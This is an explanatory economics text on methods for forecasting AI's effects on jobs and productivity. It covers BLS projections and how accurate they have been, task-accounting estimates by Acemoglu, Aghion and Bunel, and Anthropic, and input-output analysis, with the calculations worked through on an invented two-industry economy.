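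A structural break is a lasting change in a model's coefficients, whatever the cause. One kind, described in the Lucas critique, occurs when people change their behaviour because policy rules have changed.

The Lucas critique applies to only some of AI's effects, because AI is not a government policy. It applies to policies adopted in response to AI, such as a tax on automation, and its logic extends to decisions that depend on expectations about AI. If students avoid accounting or employers stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work, past data on wages and hiring become a poor guide to the future even before AI has done much.

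The direct saving of labour causes a structural break even if expectations do not change. In the invented economy, a regression of business-services employment on output that used only data from before the shock would overpredict the industry's employment after it by a third.

A structural break is not yet a serious problem for next year's forecast, because the effects of AI on total US employment and productivity are still small. Over ten years, it could be the largest source of error. Econometricians can re-estimate a model after a break, but they need several years of new data, during which the technology may change again. Lee argues that the relationship between exposure and jobs will probably keep shifting as AI improves, and that new ways of using it can abruptly change the speed and breadth of its effects. If so, econometricians will have to correct their models more than once.

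### Electricity and computers as precedents

Because AI has a short history, forecasters often use the history of earlier technologies to estimate how quickly it will spread. They usually choose electricity and computers because both came to be used in almost every industry and took decades to raise measured productivity.

Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but productivity growth in American factories did not jump until the 1920s. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth picked up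 only in the mid-1990s.

Part of the lag comes from how statisticians measure output. Suppose 5% of business-services workers in the invented economy spend a year redesigning their firms' work around AI. The industry's measured output falls by about $10bn, because statisticians do not count most of what these workers produce, such as new routines and training. Measured productivity falls while the firms invest and rises later, when the investment increases their output.

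The history of employment also supports the case for gradual change. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found that the mix of American jobs changed less between 1990 and 2017, when computers and the internet spread through offices, than in any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. Individual occupations shrank, but slowly. The number of word processors and typists began to decline when microcomputers arrived in the early 1980s, and fell by 80% between 1999 and 2018.

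There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster. Firms can use it on computers they already own, without rewiring a factory, and it can write some of the software needed to fit it into their work. The rise of agents from almost none of OpenRouter's traffic to most of it in under two years suggests that AI's uses can also change quickly. But adopting AI still requires reassigning responsibilities, satisfying regulators and deciding who is liable for mistakes.

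The choice of precedent strongly affects a forecast. If the 25% saving in business services takes 40 years to spread, as electricity's gains did, the labour needed per unit of output falls by 0.7% a year. If it takes ten years, the fall is 2.8% a year. Two or three precedents, chosen because they turned out to be important, cannot show which figure is more likely. They are better evidence for reorganisation coming before large productivity gains than for how long the reorganisation will take.

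### How the US government projects jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes ten-year employment projections for about 800 occupations, which careers advisers and education planners use. They are the main official example of projecting from past trends. According to BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter of its methods handbook, the agency works in six steps:

1. It projects the labour force from population projections and trends in the share of each group that works or looks for work.
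2. It uses a model of the whole economy to project GDP, assuming full employment in the final year.
3. It divides GDP into the goods and services that final buyers will purchase.
4. It uses an input-output model to calculate how much each industry must produce.
5. It projects each industry's employment from its output, its wages relative to its prices, and a time trend that represents technological change.
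6. It divides each industry's jobs among occupations, starting from the current mix and adjusting it for expected changes.

Technology therefore enters the projection mainly through the time trend and analysts' adjustments. Suppose business services in the invented economy have needed 1% less labour per unit of output each year, and output will grow by 20% in ten years. Employment then rises from 1.2 million to 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.99^10 = 1.30 million. If clerks remain a tenth of the staff, their number grows from 120,000 to 130,000. If analysts decide that AI will reduce the clerks' share to 8%, the number of clerks falls to 104,000, but the industry's total stays at 1.30 million because other occupations gain the jobs that clerks lose. To include the full AI shock, the analysts would also have to raise the industry's projected productivity, which would reduce its employment to 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.75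 = 1.08 million.

The assumption of full employment is at least as important. BLS makes this assumption so that the projections show long-term changes in the mix of jobs rather than the business cycle. But it also means that the projections cannot show AI causing lasting mass unemployment.

### How BLS includes AI

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, updated in August 2026, defends this assumption by arguing that employers take time to work out how to use new technology, but acknowledges that AI may speed up progress. BLS adjusts its projections only where it finds convincing evidence. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) write in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* that the agency's methods are "not designed to capture extremely rapid technological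 change".

Two earlier BLS decisions illustrate this caution. In the early 2000s, BLS judged that digital cameras would reduce the number of people processing film. It projected a fall of 23.6% between 2004 and 2014, but the actual fall was about 67%. In the 2010s, it made no adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. BLS was right to wait on self-driving trucks, but it greatly underestimated the effect of digital cameras, even though it predicted the direction correctly.

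For AI, BLS staff used published exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, then judged each one separately. In the 2023–33 projections, they expected AI to help reduce the number of insurance claims adjusters by 4.4%. They expected the number of software developers to grow by 17.9%, partly because customers could buy more software if it became cheaper. Such judgements depend heavily on how buyers respond to lower prices, which the exposure scores don't measure.

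BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. It projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 4.0%, or about 752,000, while computer and mathematical jobs will grow by 7.3%. A year earlier, BLS had projected a 3.9% fall in office jobs for 2024–34, so the figure barely changed despite another year of rapid progress in AI.

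BLS now also sorts occupations into four categories of AI exposure. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines three ratings of what AI could do with two measures of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The ratings are based on AI no more capable than that of mid-2023. BLS warns that a high category is not a forecast of job losses, and the categories are best read as a ranking of occupations.

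### How accurate the projections have been

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) checks its projections for 2014–24 in *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. It correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of the 22 major occupational groups, but 18 of the groups grew, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82% of the time. For detailed occupations, the errors in projected shares of employment were only about 7% smaller than if BLS had assumed that no share would change. For 2008–18, BLS was right about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole just 52% of the time.

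BLS has also tended to understate changes in the mix of jobs, by a factor of two to three according to an estimate in Heppner's *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (2025). For example, BLS projected that data scientist jobs would grow by 23%, but they grew by 553%.

People who predicted rapid automation made the opposite error. A 2022 BLS study looked at 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation, including Frey and Osborne, had used as examples of jobs at risk. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6% for all jobs. BLS had projected 7.8%.

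Despite that close match, BLS made large errors in both directions for individual occupations. It expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 2.9%, but it fell by 41.3%. The number of telemarketers fell by 50.9% instead of 11.1%. The number of customer service representatives grew by 32.0% instead of 17.7%, and the number of interpreters and translators grew by 49.4% instead of 22.2%. BLS attributed most of the loss of programming jobs to offshoring, and most of the loss of telemarketing jobs to caller ID and "do not call" lists, so automation was not necessarily to blame for the declines.

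The study also compares Frey and Osborne's figure of 47% of jobs at risk with past job losses. An occupation that loses nearly half its jobs in 20 years shrinks by about 25% a decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only about 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they held 9% of all jobs in 1999. Frey and Osborne did not offer the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and this comparison is strong evidence against reading it as one. The 27 occupations were prominent examples, not a representative sample of those with high scores.

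Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, provides a fairer test by using the scores for all the occupations he could match. Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated more automatable grew more slowly between 2010 and 2019. The scores accounted for 18.5% of the variation in occupations' growth, BLS projections for 25.6%, and the two together for just over a third. The scores contained information missing from the BLS projections, even though the feared collapse in jobs did not happen. They were also closely related to how routine each occupation's work was, so they may have worked partly by identifying jobs that older computers were already replacing. Frey and Osborne also published them in 2013, three years into the period.

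The 2022 study and Atalay's test both use employment data that end before ChatGPT's release. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had identified as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry, the fall was 1.6%. Customer service representatives, who had done much better than projected in the 2010s, declined by 4.8% in that year, almost as much as the 5.0% that BLS had projected for the decade from 2023 to 2033. These figures do not separate AI from other causes such as offshoring.

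## Adding up savings on tasks

Past trends contain little information about a technology that has only begun to spread, so many economists start with what they can measure now. They estimate how much labour AI saves on particular tasks, then add up the savings across the whole economy. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting". Acemoglu used it to produce his forecast of 0.66% over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel used it to produce theirs of 6.8%.

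### Hulten's theorem

The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small improvements in an efficient economy, it states that

d ln TFP = Σ (sales(i) / GDP) × d ln A(i)

Here A(i) is the productivity of activity i, which can be an industry, a firm or a task, and d ln means a small proportional change. The gain for the whole economy is the sum of the gains in each activity, each weighted by that activity's sales relative to GDP.

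In the invented economy, AI saves business services $18bn a year in wages. That is 9% of the industry's $200bn output, so its productivity rises by about 9%. The industry's weight is its output divided by GDP, 200/300 or two thirds, so the gain for the whole economy is two thirds of 9%, or 6%. Starting from wages gives the same answer, because the industry's wages are 24% of GDP, AI saves 25% of them, and 24% × 25% = 6%.

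The weights for all industries add up to 2 in this economy because total output is twice GDP. This does not double-count the gains, because a 1% productivity gain in every industry lowers both each firm's own costs and the prices of the inputs it buys from others. The economy as a whole therefore gains 2%.

An economist can use the theorem without knowing who buys from whom or how buyers respond to lower prices. In an efficient economy, people and firms have already arranged their purchases about as well as they can, so small rearrangements bring almost no further gain. This makes the calculation easy but limits it to small changes.

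The theorem also does not forecast employment. If the 300,000 workers whom business services no longer needs all find equally productive jobs, GDP rises by 6%. If none of them finds work, the economy produces the same GDP with 10% less labour. TFP still rises by 6%, because labour receives 60% of income.

### The same formula with different inputs

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of the theorem to tasks. The formula is

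TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour share

The calculation includes the labour share because AI saves wages on these tasks but not the cost of buildings and equipment. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will lower the cost of 4.6% of all tasks within ten years (20% × 23%). Wages for those tasks are about 2.5% of GDP, and AI saves 27% of those wages. In *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024), AI affects 30% of tasks, wages for those tasks are about 17% of GDP, and AI saves 40% of those wages.

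The MIT Stone Center sets the two groups of inputs side by side. Putting Aghion and Bunel's values into Acemoglu's calculation one at a time shows how much each disagreement matters:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
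| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The labour share hardly affects the estimate. Aghion and Bunel took their labour share of 57% from the first draft of Acemoglu's paper. That draft's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave a gain of at most 0.71%.

Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points a year, which they call a median, is the product of three values they chose and one they borrowed. When they use the lowest and highest values they consider relevant for each input, the result ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Korinek and colleagues use a similar formula with three sets of inputs for their scenarios.

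### How much work is exposed

The exposed share of GDP is the largest source of disagreement. Acemoglu's 20% comes from the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. A study for the International Labour Organization rated tasks similarly and found 18.5% for advanced countries. Aghion and Bunel instead use an International Monetary Fund working paper that rates occupations by the abilities they require and finds about 60% exposed in the United States.

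Aghion and Bunel simply assume that the share of GDP is similar to that 60%, which is not itself a share of GDP. Rating whole occupations also counts all the work in an exposed job, including tasks AI doesn't help with. As a measure of what AI could do in 2023, 60% is probably too high.

But Acemoglu's 20% may be too low even for that AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) starts from the same ratings and calculates that 40% of labour income is exposed, almost twice as much. The way economists convert ratings into income can therefore double a forecast, even when they agree on what AI can do. The forecasts also run to 2034, more than a decade after the ratings were made.

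### How much of it is worth automating

Acemoglu's 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which compared the cost of computer vision systems, AI that interprets images, with the wages they would save. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that 80% of the vision tasks could technically be automated, but only 23%, measured by pay, were also worth automating. The difference came largely from the expense of adapting a system to one firm's needs, known as the "last mile".

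For example, suppose a firm has 20 inspectors who each earn $60,000 a year and spend a tenth of their time checking labels. Automating the checks would save $120,000 a year. If a system costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain, it would lose the firm money, though two such firms could profitably share one.

Aghion and Bunel object that the 23% reflects current costs, which will fall. Svanberg and colleagues project that the share will rise to about 50% in ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and to about 80% if they fall by 50% a year. Aghion and Bunel chose the 50% share because the price of computing power had been falling by about 22% a year. That trend supports their choice less than it appears to, because cheaper computing power does little to reduce the cost of fitting a system to a particular firm.

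Their other objection, that computer vision is a poor guide to generative AI, is more convincing. A firm can subscribe to a general-purpose language model and use it for hundreds of tasks without building a system for each. This avoids much of the last-mile cost that kept the share at 23%, so later technology has made that figure more clearly outdated than any of Acemoglu's other inputs.

Usage data don't measure how many tasks AI would make cheaper. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in earlier research. But a task counts once it appears often enough in the data, whether or not using AI for it saved money. The data can also miss tasks on which AI would save money, because firms can be slow to adopt it.

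### Workplace experiments

Acemoglu's saving of 27% is the average of two experiments. In one, a company gradually gave its customer-support staff a tool that suggested replies in online chats, and their productivity rose by 14%. In the other, researchers gave professionals writing tasks, and those allowed to use ChatGPT finished in 40% less time.

He left out an experiment in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 56% sooner, because it tested a single narrow task. Aghion and Bunel include it. They also use a gain of 25% for customer support, because the effect grew over the first few months. These two choices bring their average to 40%.

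These averages mix two different measures. A person who finishes an hour's work in 36 minutes has saved 40% of the time but can produce 67% more per hour. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in the appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI*, convert the results of seven studies to a common measure:

| Work | Period | Measured effect | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 2020–21 | 15% more output | 15% |
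| Coding by freelancers | 2022 | 56% less time | 126% |
| Professional writing | 2022 | 40% less time | 67% |
| Business consulting | 2023 | 39% better answers | 39% |
| Emails and text assessment | 2023 | 29% less time | 41% |
| Coding at three firms | 2022–23 | 26% more output | 26% |
| Coding at Ant Group in China | 2023 | 70% more output | 70% |

The average rise is about 55%, or 41% without the coding studies. The conversion makes little difference to Acemoglu's input because he needs the saving in labour. Producing 14% more per hour means using 12% less labour for the same output, and the average of 12% and 40% is 26%.

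The savings are less certain to appear in a whole firm's results. Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to do so, while many employees with access to the same tool would use it badly or not at all. Researchers also tend to choose tasks with a clear beginning and end. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, cites a trial in which AI saved no time on complete software features, and notes that other studies have found that tasks took longer with AI.

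Saving time on a task may not benefit the firm financially. If an employee spends a quarter of the week writing and AI cuts that time by 40%, a tenth of the week becomes free. The firm gains only if the employee does something useful with that time or the firm pays for fewer hours. If reports still have to wait for a manager's approval, clients may not receive them any sooner. The experiments also measure time, so the price of the software still has to be subtracted from the value of the time saved.

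Other evidence suggests that the experiments understate the gains. All seven studies tested tools from 2020 to 2023, which are far less capable than current ones. Users also improve with practice. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to succeed at them. The saving per task is likely to change over the ten years of the forecast, so a single number from an early experiment cannot represent it well.

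### Replacing experiments with usage data

To avoid relying on a handful of experiments, Anthropic, which sells Claude, used 100,000 of its users' conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The estimated saving averaged 80%. Anthropic matched the tasks to occupations in O\*NET, weighted them by working time and pay, and counted no saving on tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

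Anthropic's estimate was 1.8 points of extra labour productivity growth a year for ten years, or about 1.1 points of TFP growth, which is around 16 times Acemoglu's figure. According to *AI Economics* (2026), both estimate that AI can affect work accounting for roughly 18–20% of wages, Acemoglu by asking what AI could do and Anthropic by looking at what people use it for. The estimates differ because Anthropic uses a larger saving and assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years, whereas Acemoglu counts AI as cost-effective on less than a quarter of exposed tasks.

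An 80% saving is a doubtful measure of what employers gain. Claude has no data on the time people spend checking and correcting its work after a conversation ends, and people bring it the tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of how long work takes on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of the tasks by length, Claude's estimates scored 0.44 and the developers' own scored 0.50. Claude's score is respectable, but the test did not check its estimates of how much time AI saves.

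In January 2026, Anthropic multiplied the savings by Claude's estimated success rate on each task. This reduced the gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app and to 1.0 for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. The estimates could still be too low, partly because they all assume that AI will not improve for ten years.

### Acemoglu's case for low inputs

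Acemoglu believes that even his own estimate of 0.66% may be too high. The early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, such as answering routine customer questions, where it is clear what a good result is. He expects smaller savings on many of the remaining tasks, because they depend on context and have no objective measure of success from which AI could learn.

Anthropic's usage data are evidence against a steep fall in savings as work gets more difficult. In the Claude app, tasks that require a high school education go 9 times as fast with AI, and those that require a college degree go 12 times as fast. Success rates are only slightly lower for college-level tasks, at 66% against 70% for the simplest. These data are more relevant than AI's recent success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. But difficulty measured by years of schooling is not the same as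 the difficulty Acemoglu describes, and the success rates rely on Claude's own judgement, which is least reliable where success has no objective measure.

He also doubts that companies are building the most useful kind of AI. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he argues that generative AI could bring larger gains if companies put it to better use. He would prefer tools that give a biotechnologist new information to ones that replace customer-service staff. If the industry changed direction, his formula would need different inputs and would miss some of the benefits.

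### Large changes

Hulten's theorem is a good approximation for Acemoglu's inputs, in which AI saves about a quarter of the labour cost on less than a twentieth of tasks. The effect of a much larger shock also depends on how buyers respond. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) show in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that the theorem then leaves out important influences, including elasticities of substitution and links between industries.

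A simplified version of the invented economy, with labour as the only input, shows how much this matters. Business services employs 40% of workers. The table gives the rise in the whole economy's output if everyone who loses a job finds another:

| Elasticity of substitution between the two industries | AI saves 25% of labour in business services | AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (buyers want both in fixed proportions) | 11% | 56% |
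| 1 (buyers spend a fixed share of income on each) | 12% | 151% |
| 2 (buyers switch readily to whichever is cheaper) | 13% | 360% |
| Adding up savings (40% × the saving) | 10% | 36% |

The answers are all close when the saving is 25%, but when it is 90% the largest is ten times the smallest. If buyers want fixed proportions, even free business services would raise output by only 67%, because 60% of the workforce would still be needed to produce everything else at the old level. This is an extreme case of the Baumol effect, which appears whenever the elasticity is below 1. *Estimating productivity gains* effectively assumes an elasticity of 1, because it averages the logarithms of the savings. Models that let prices and industry sizes change can include these responses. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* uses such a model and finds 0.25 to 0.6 points of extra TFP growth a year.

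### Capital, new products and research

When AI makes production cheaper, investment becomes more profitable and firms buy more buildings and machines. This extra capital raises output per worker but not TFP. If capital eventually grows in line with output, economists can estimate the gain in labour productivity by dividing the TFP gain by the labour share. In the invented economy, this gives a gain of 6% / 0.6 = 10%. The same adjustment turns Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP a year into the 0.12 points of labour productivity that Haskel and Corrado attribute to him.

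It also raises Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 points to about 1 point a year. That falls within the 0.8 to 1.3 points they get from a separate comparison with past technologies. The lower figure assumes a boost like the one from digital technology in the United States around 2000, and the higher figure assumes one like that from electricity in Europe in the 1920s. The agreement is weak support for either estimate, because the comparison assumes that AI will matter as much as those technologies did.

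New products are harder to include because the theorem weights each activity by its current sales, and a product that does not exist yet has none. An economist who used it in 1990 to forecast the effect of the internet could have counted cheaper mail and faster record-keeping, but would have given online search a weight of zero. Tasks that people will do only because AI makes them possible also get a weight of zero.

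Research has a small weight too, although its results can benefit every industry. Suppose researchers' wages are 2% of GDP in the invented economy and AI halves the labour needed for each discovery. The formula gives a one-off gain of 1%. Suppose instead that the researchers all keep their jobs and make twice as many discoveries. If this raises annual growth by half a percentage point, the economy is about 5% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and the gap keeps widening.

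Aghion and Bunel say their estimate could be a lower bound because it leaves out AI's effect on research. In their forecast, the boost to growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI, whereas faster research could raise growth permanently. They also caution that although AI can propose millions of new materials, someone still has to test them in a laboratory. They warn that the few large technology companies that already control much of the data and computing power could keep out innovative competitors, which would reduce the gains from AI.

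## Input-output analysis

With input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, economists can calculate which industries would need fewer workers because of AI, and how much people would have to increase their purchases for everyone to keep a job. Adding up savings on tasks gives only a single gain for the whole economy. Economists start from a table of what every industry sells to every other, and assume that each industry keeps using the same mix of inputs unless they change that mix in the model.

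### From the table of sales to total output

For the invented economy, the table looks like this, in billions of dollars a year:

| | Bought by business services | Bought by all other industries | Final demand | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business services | 20 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| All other industries | 40 | 160 | 200 | 400 |
| Wages | 72 | 108 | | |
| Income of capital owners | 68 | 52 | | |
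| Total | 200 | 400 | 300 | |

The first two rows show who buys each industry's output. The first two columns show what each industry pays for, and what remains after products and wages goes to the owners of its capital. Final demand totals $300bn, which is GDP.

Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives its technical coefficients. For every $1 of output, business services use $0.10 of their own services and $0.20 of other products. The other industries use $0.20 of business services and $0.40 of their own products.

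Each industry has to produce enough for both groups of customers, other firms and final buyers:

x = Ax + f

Here x is the list of outputs, A is the table of technical coefficients and f is final demand. Written out for the two industries, with s for the output of business services and r for the output of the rest, this is

s = 0.1s + 0.2r + 100

r = 0.2s + 0.4r + 200

The solution is x = (I − A)⁻¹f, where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1 for tables of numbers. Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. In this economy its rows are (1.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.8), so

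s = 1.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 200

r = 0.4 × 100 + 1.8 × 200 = 400

The inverse adds up an endless series of rounds of orders. Suppose households buy another $1m of business services. To supply them, the industry needs $100,000 of its own services and $200,000 of other products. Making those takes another $50,000 of services and $100,000 of other products, and each later round is half the size of the one before. Including the original $1m, the total comes to $1.2m of services and $0.4m of other products, which is the first column of the inverse.

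### The AI shock

To calculate employment, an economist multiplies each industry's output by the number of workers it needs per unit of output. AI cuts this number from 6 to 4.5 workers per $1m of output in business services, while the other industries still need 4.5. If final demand stays the same, so does each industry's output, and the economy needs 2.7 million workers instead of 3 million.

The inverse also shows whose purchases the other 300,000 were serving:

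| | Workers needed per $1m of final demand, before | After | Final demand | Fall in workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business services | 9.0 | 7.2 | $100bn | 180,000 |
| All other industries | 10.5 | 9.9 | $200bn | 120,000 |

Two fifths of the lost jobs were in services that other firms used to make their own products. Whether those jobs come back depends on sales of products such as cars and food, as well as business services.

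For all 3 million people to work, final demand has to rise by a factor of 3.0/2.7, or 11.1%, if its mix stays the same. Hulten's theorem gave a productivity gain of only 6% for the same shock, which is the extra output from the same labour and capital. The input-output calculation assumes that firms can also get 11.1% more buildings and machines, because each industry uses them in fixed proportion to its output. Capital earns 40% of income, so the additional capital accounts for about 4 points of the 11.1%. If firms cannot get this capital, or have to wait several years for it, they cannot employ everyone at the old ratio of capital to output, even if demand rises enough.

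### The price version

The same coefficients can be used to calculate prices. An industry's price has to cover the products it buys, its wages and its owners' income. If wages and owners' income come to v per unit of output, the prices p are

p(s) = 0.1p(s) + 0.2p(r) + v(s)

p(r) = 0.2p(s) + 0.4p(r) + v(r)

Before the shock, v is 0.70 in business services and 0.40 in the rest, and both prices are 1. AI saves $18bn of wages on $200bn of output, which lowers v in business services to 0.61. If firms pass on the whole saving, the price of business services falls by 10.8% to 0.892, and the price of other products falls by 3.6% to 0.964. Other products become cheaper, even though AI has not changed how they are made, because their producers pay less for services.

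Final buyers save 10.8% of $100bn and 3.6% of $200bn, a total of $18bn. That is 6% of GDP, the same as the productivity gain. The 300,000 displaced workers used to earn the same amount, so the buyers' savings alone do not pay for more purchases. If total spending falls by $18bn with the lost wages, people buy the same products as before at lower prices, and nobody is rehired.

Suppose instead that total spending stays at $300bn, perhaps because the government supports the unemployed. It now buys 6.4% more, and 172,000 of the 300,000 jobs return. For all of them to return, spending would have to rise to about $313bn. An economist has to assume one of these outcomes, because neither version of the basic model includes the rules that equilibrium models add for how people respond to lower prices.

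### Leontief and Duchin's study of automation

Leontief and Duchin (1986), in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, used input-output analysis to forecast how computers, robots and electronic office equipment would change US employment up to 2000. Their model covered 89 industries and 53 occupations. They changed the technical coefficients and the labour needed per unit of output to represent the spread of computers. They took most of final demand from government projections. Investment depended on how fast each industry grew, so the model included the workers needed to build the new equipment.

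They compared four scenarios:

1. Technology does not change after 1980.
2. Firms adopt computer-based equipment at a moderate pace.
3. Firms adopt it quickly.
4. Firms adopt it quickly, and final demand is only as high as the expected labour force can supply.

According to the National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987), a review by a panel of experts, Leontief and Duchin's main result was that with computers, the economy would need about 8–12% fewer workers in 2000 than it would to produce the same output with unchanged technology. This was not a forecast of 8–12% unemployment; in the first three scenarios, the economy needed more workers than it was likely to have. Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed a smooth transition.

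US unemployment averaged 4% in 2000, which fits that conclusion but is little evidence for or against the 8–12% figure. Checking that figure would require knowing how many workers the country would have needed in 2000 with 1980 technology.

The forecasts for individual occupations are easier to check. In the fourth scenario, total employment grew by 34% between 1982 and 1995. Clerical employment fell by 1.4%, while the number of farm workers rose by 46%, raising their share of all jobs from 3.0% to 3.3%. The share actually fell, reaching 2% in 2000 according to Autor (2015) in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*. Leontief and Duchin had let only computers raise productivity. Computers did little for farming, so the model projected more farm workers as the economy grew, even though farms had been producing more with fewer people for decades. Anyone who adds AI to an input-output model and leaves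 all other technology unchanged will make the same mistake.

The National Academies panel found this a serious defect. It also objected that the study based its estimates of labour saved on a few case studies, assumed that computers would spread quickly, and did not allow for firms buying more clerical work as it became cheaper. David Howell's study of industrial robots, which the panel also reviewed, shows how much the results depend on the assumed speed of adoption. Howell used 86 industries and estimated that robots would displace between 168,000 and 718,000 jobs by 1990. The highest estimate was about four times the lowest because it assumed about four times as many robots, 285,000 rather than 72,000. In 1986 the United States had just over 25,000.

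Input-output analysis is more reliable for explaining the past, for which the coefficients are known. In another study the panel reviewed, Young and Lawson calculated how many workers the United States would have needed to produce its 1984 output with its 1972 technology. They found that technological change reduced the labour needed per unit of output in 65 of 79 industries. In 44 of the 79, growth in final demand more than offset the labour savings. They could not tell how much of that growth happened because new technology had made products cheaper, which is what a forecaster of AI's effects on jobs would most want to know.

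### A dynamic version: the pandemic

The basic model compares two situations and leaves out how the economy gets from one to the other. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, built a version that moves forward one day at a time and used it to forecast the effect of Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown. It has 55 industries, with technical coefficients from a 2014 table. Each day, firms hire or lay off workers, households decide what to buy, and firms order supplies both for production and to refill their stocks. Each industry then produces the smallest of three amounts:

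output = min(what its workers can make, what its supplies allow, what customers order)

If an industry cannot fill all its orders, every customer receives the same proportion of what it ordered. Household spending depends partly on wages, so layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others.

Steelmakers buy restaurant meals, probably for canteens and entertaining clients, so in a model with strictly fixed coefficients, closing a country's restaurants nearly stops its steel production. To avoid this problem, Pichler and colleagues had industry analysts rate which inputs each industry could do without for two months, and let production in their model continue without those inputs.

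The forecast, published on 21 May 2020, put British GDP in the second quarter 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1%. The median forecast of banks and research institutions was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England had forecast a fall of 30%. The model's forecasts for individual industries were less accurate, with an average error of about 14 percentage points, and were poor for carmaking and air transport.

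This is an out-of-sample test, and few models of this kind have passed one. But the quarter was already half over, and Pichler and colleagues could work out the initial shock from lockdown rules and the share of each industry's work that people could do at home, so they were testing how the shock spread. For AI, the size of the shock is itself in dispute. The researchers also found afterwards that severe shocks combined with strictly fixed coefficients made the simulated economy collapse almost completely, while mild shocks with freely replaceable inputs produced too small a recession. Combinations between these extremes fitted about equally well, so the accurate total does not prove that each part of the model was right.

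The daily version can produce results that are hard to predict from the table. In the original paper, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), total output under a lockdown was about 5% lower when households kept their old spending habits than when demand fell as well. Electronics makers could not fill all their orders, and because consumers kept buying, less of their output reached the IT firms that needed it. *Simultaneous supply and demand constraints in input-output networks* (2021) reports that older input-output techniques gave impossible results for Germany, Italy and Spain when supply and demand shocks were combined.

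AI would affect such a model differently from a lockdown, because firms would have too many workers and too few customers. Suppose firms in the invented economy don't spend their $18bn saving, and households cut their spending by half of any wages they lose. The first 300,000 layoffs reduce spending by $9bn, or 3% of final demand, which eliminates another 81,000 jobs. Those layoffs reduce spending again, and total losses eventually reach about 411,000 jobs. This result depends on the assumption that the saving goes unspent. If owners spend it all, on dividends or new equipment, the extra purchases outweigh the households' cuts.

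### Data centres and spending multipliers

AI also creates demand, above all for data centres. Consultants and local governments often use the Leontief inverse to estimate how many jobs a data centre project supports. They call the total effect per dollar of spending a multiplier.

In the invented economy, another $1m of final demand for the products of the other industries raises their output by $1.8m and the output of business services by $0.4m, so the output multiplier is 2.2. GDP rises by only $1m, because firms use up the remaining $1.2m of output in production. People who claim that a project adds $2.20 to the economy for every dollar spent are usually confusing output with GDP.

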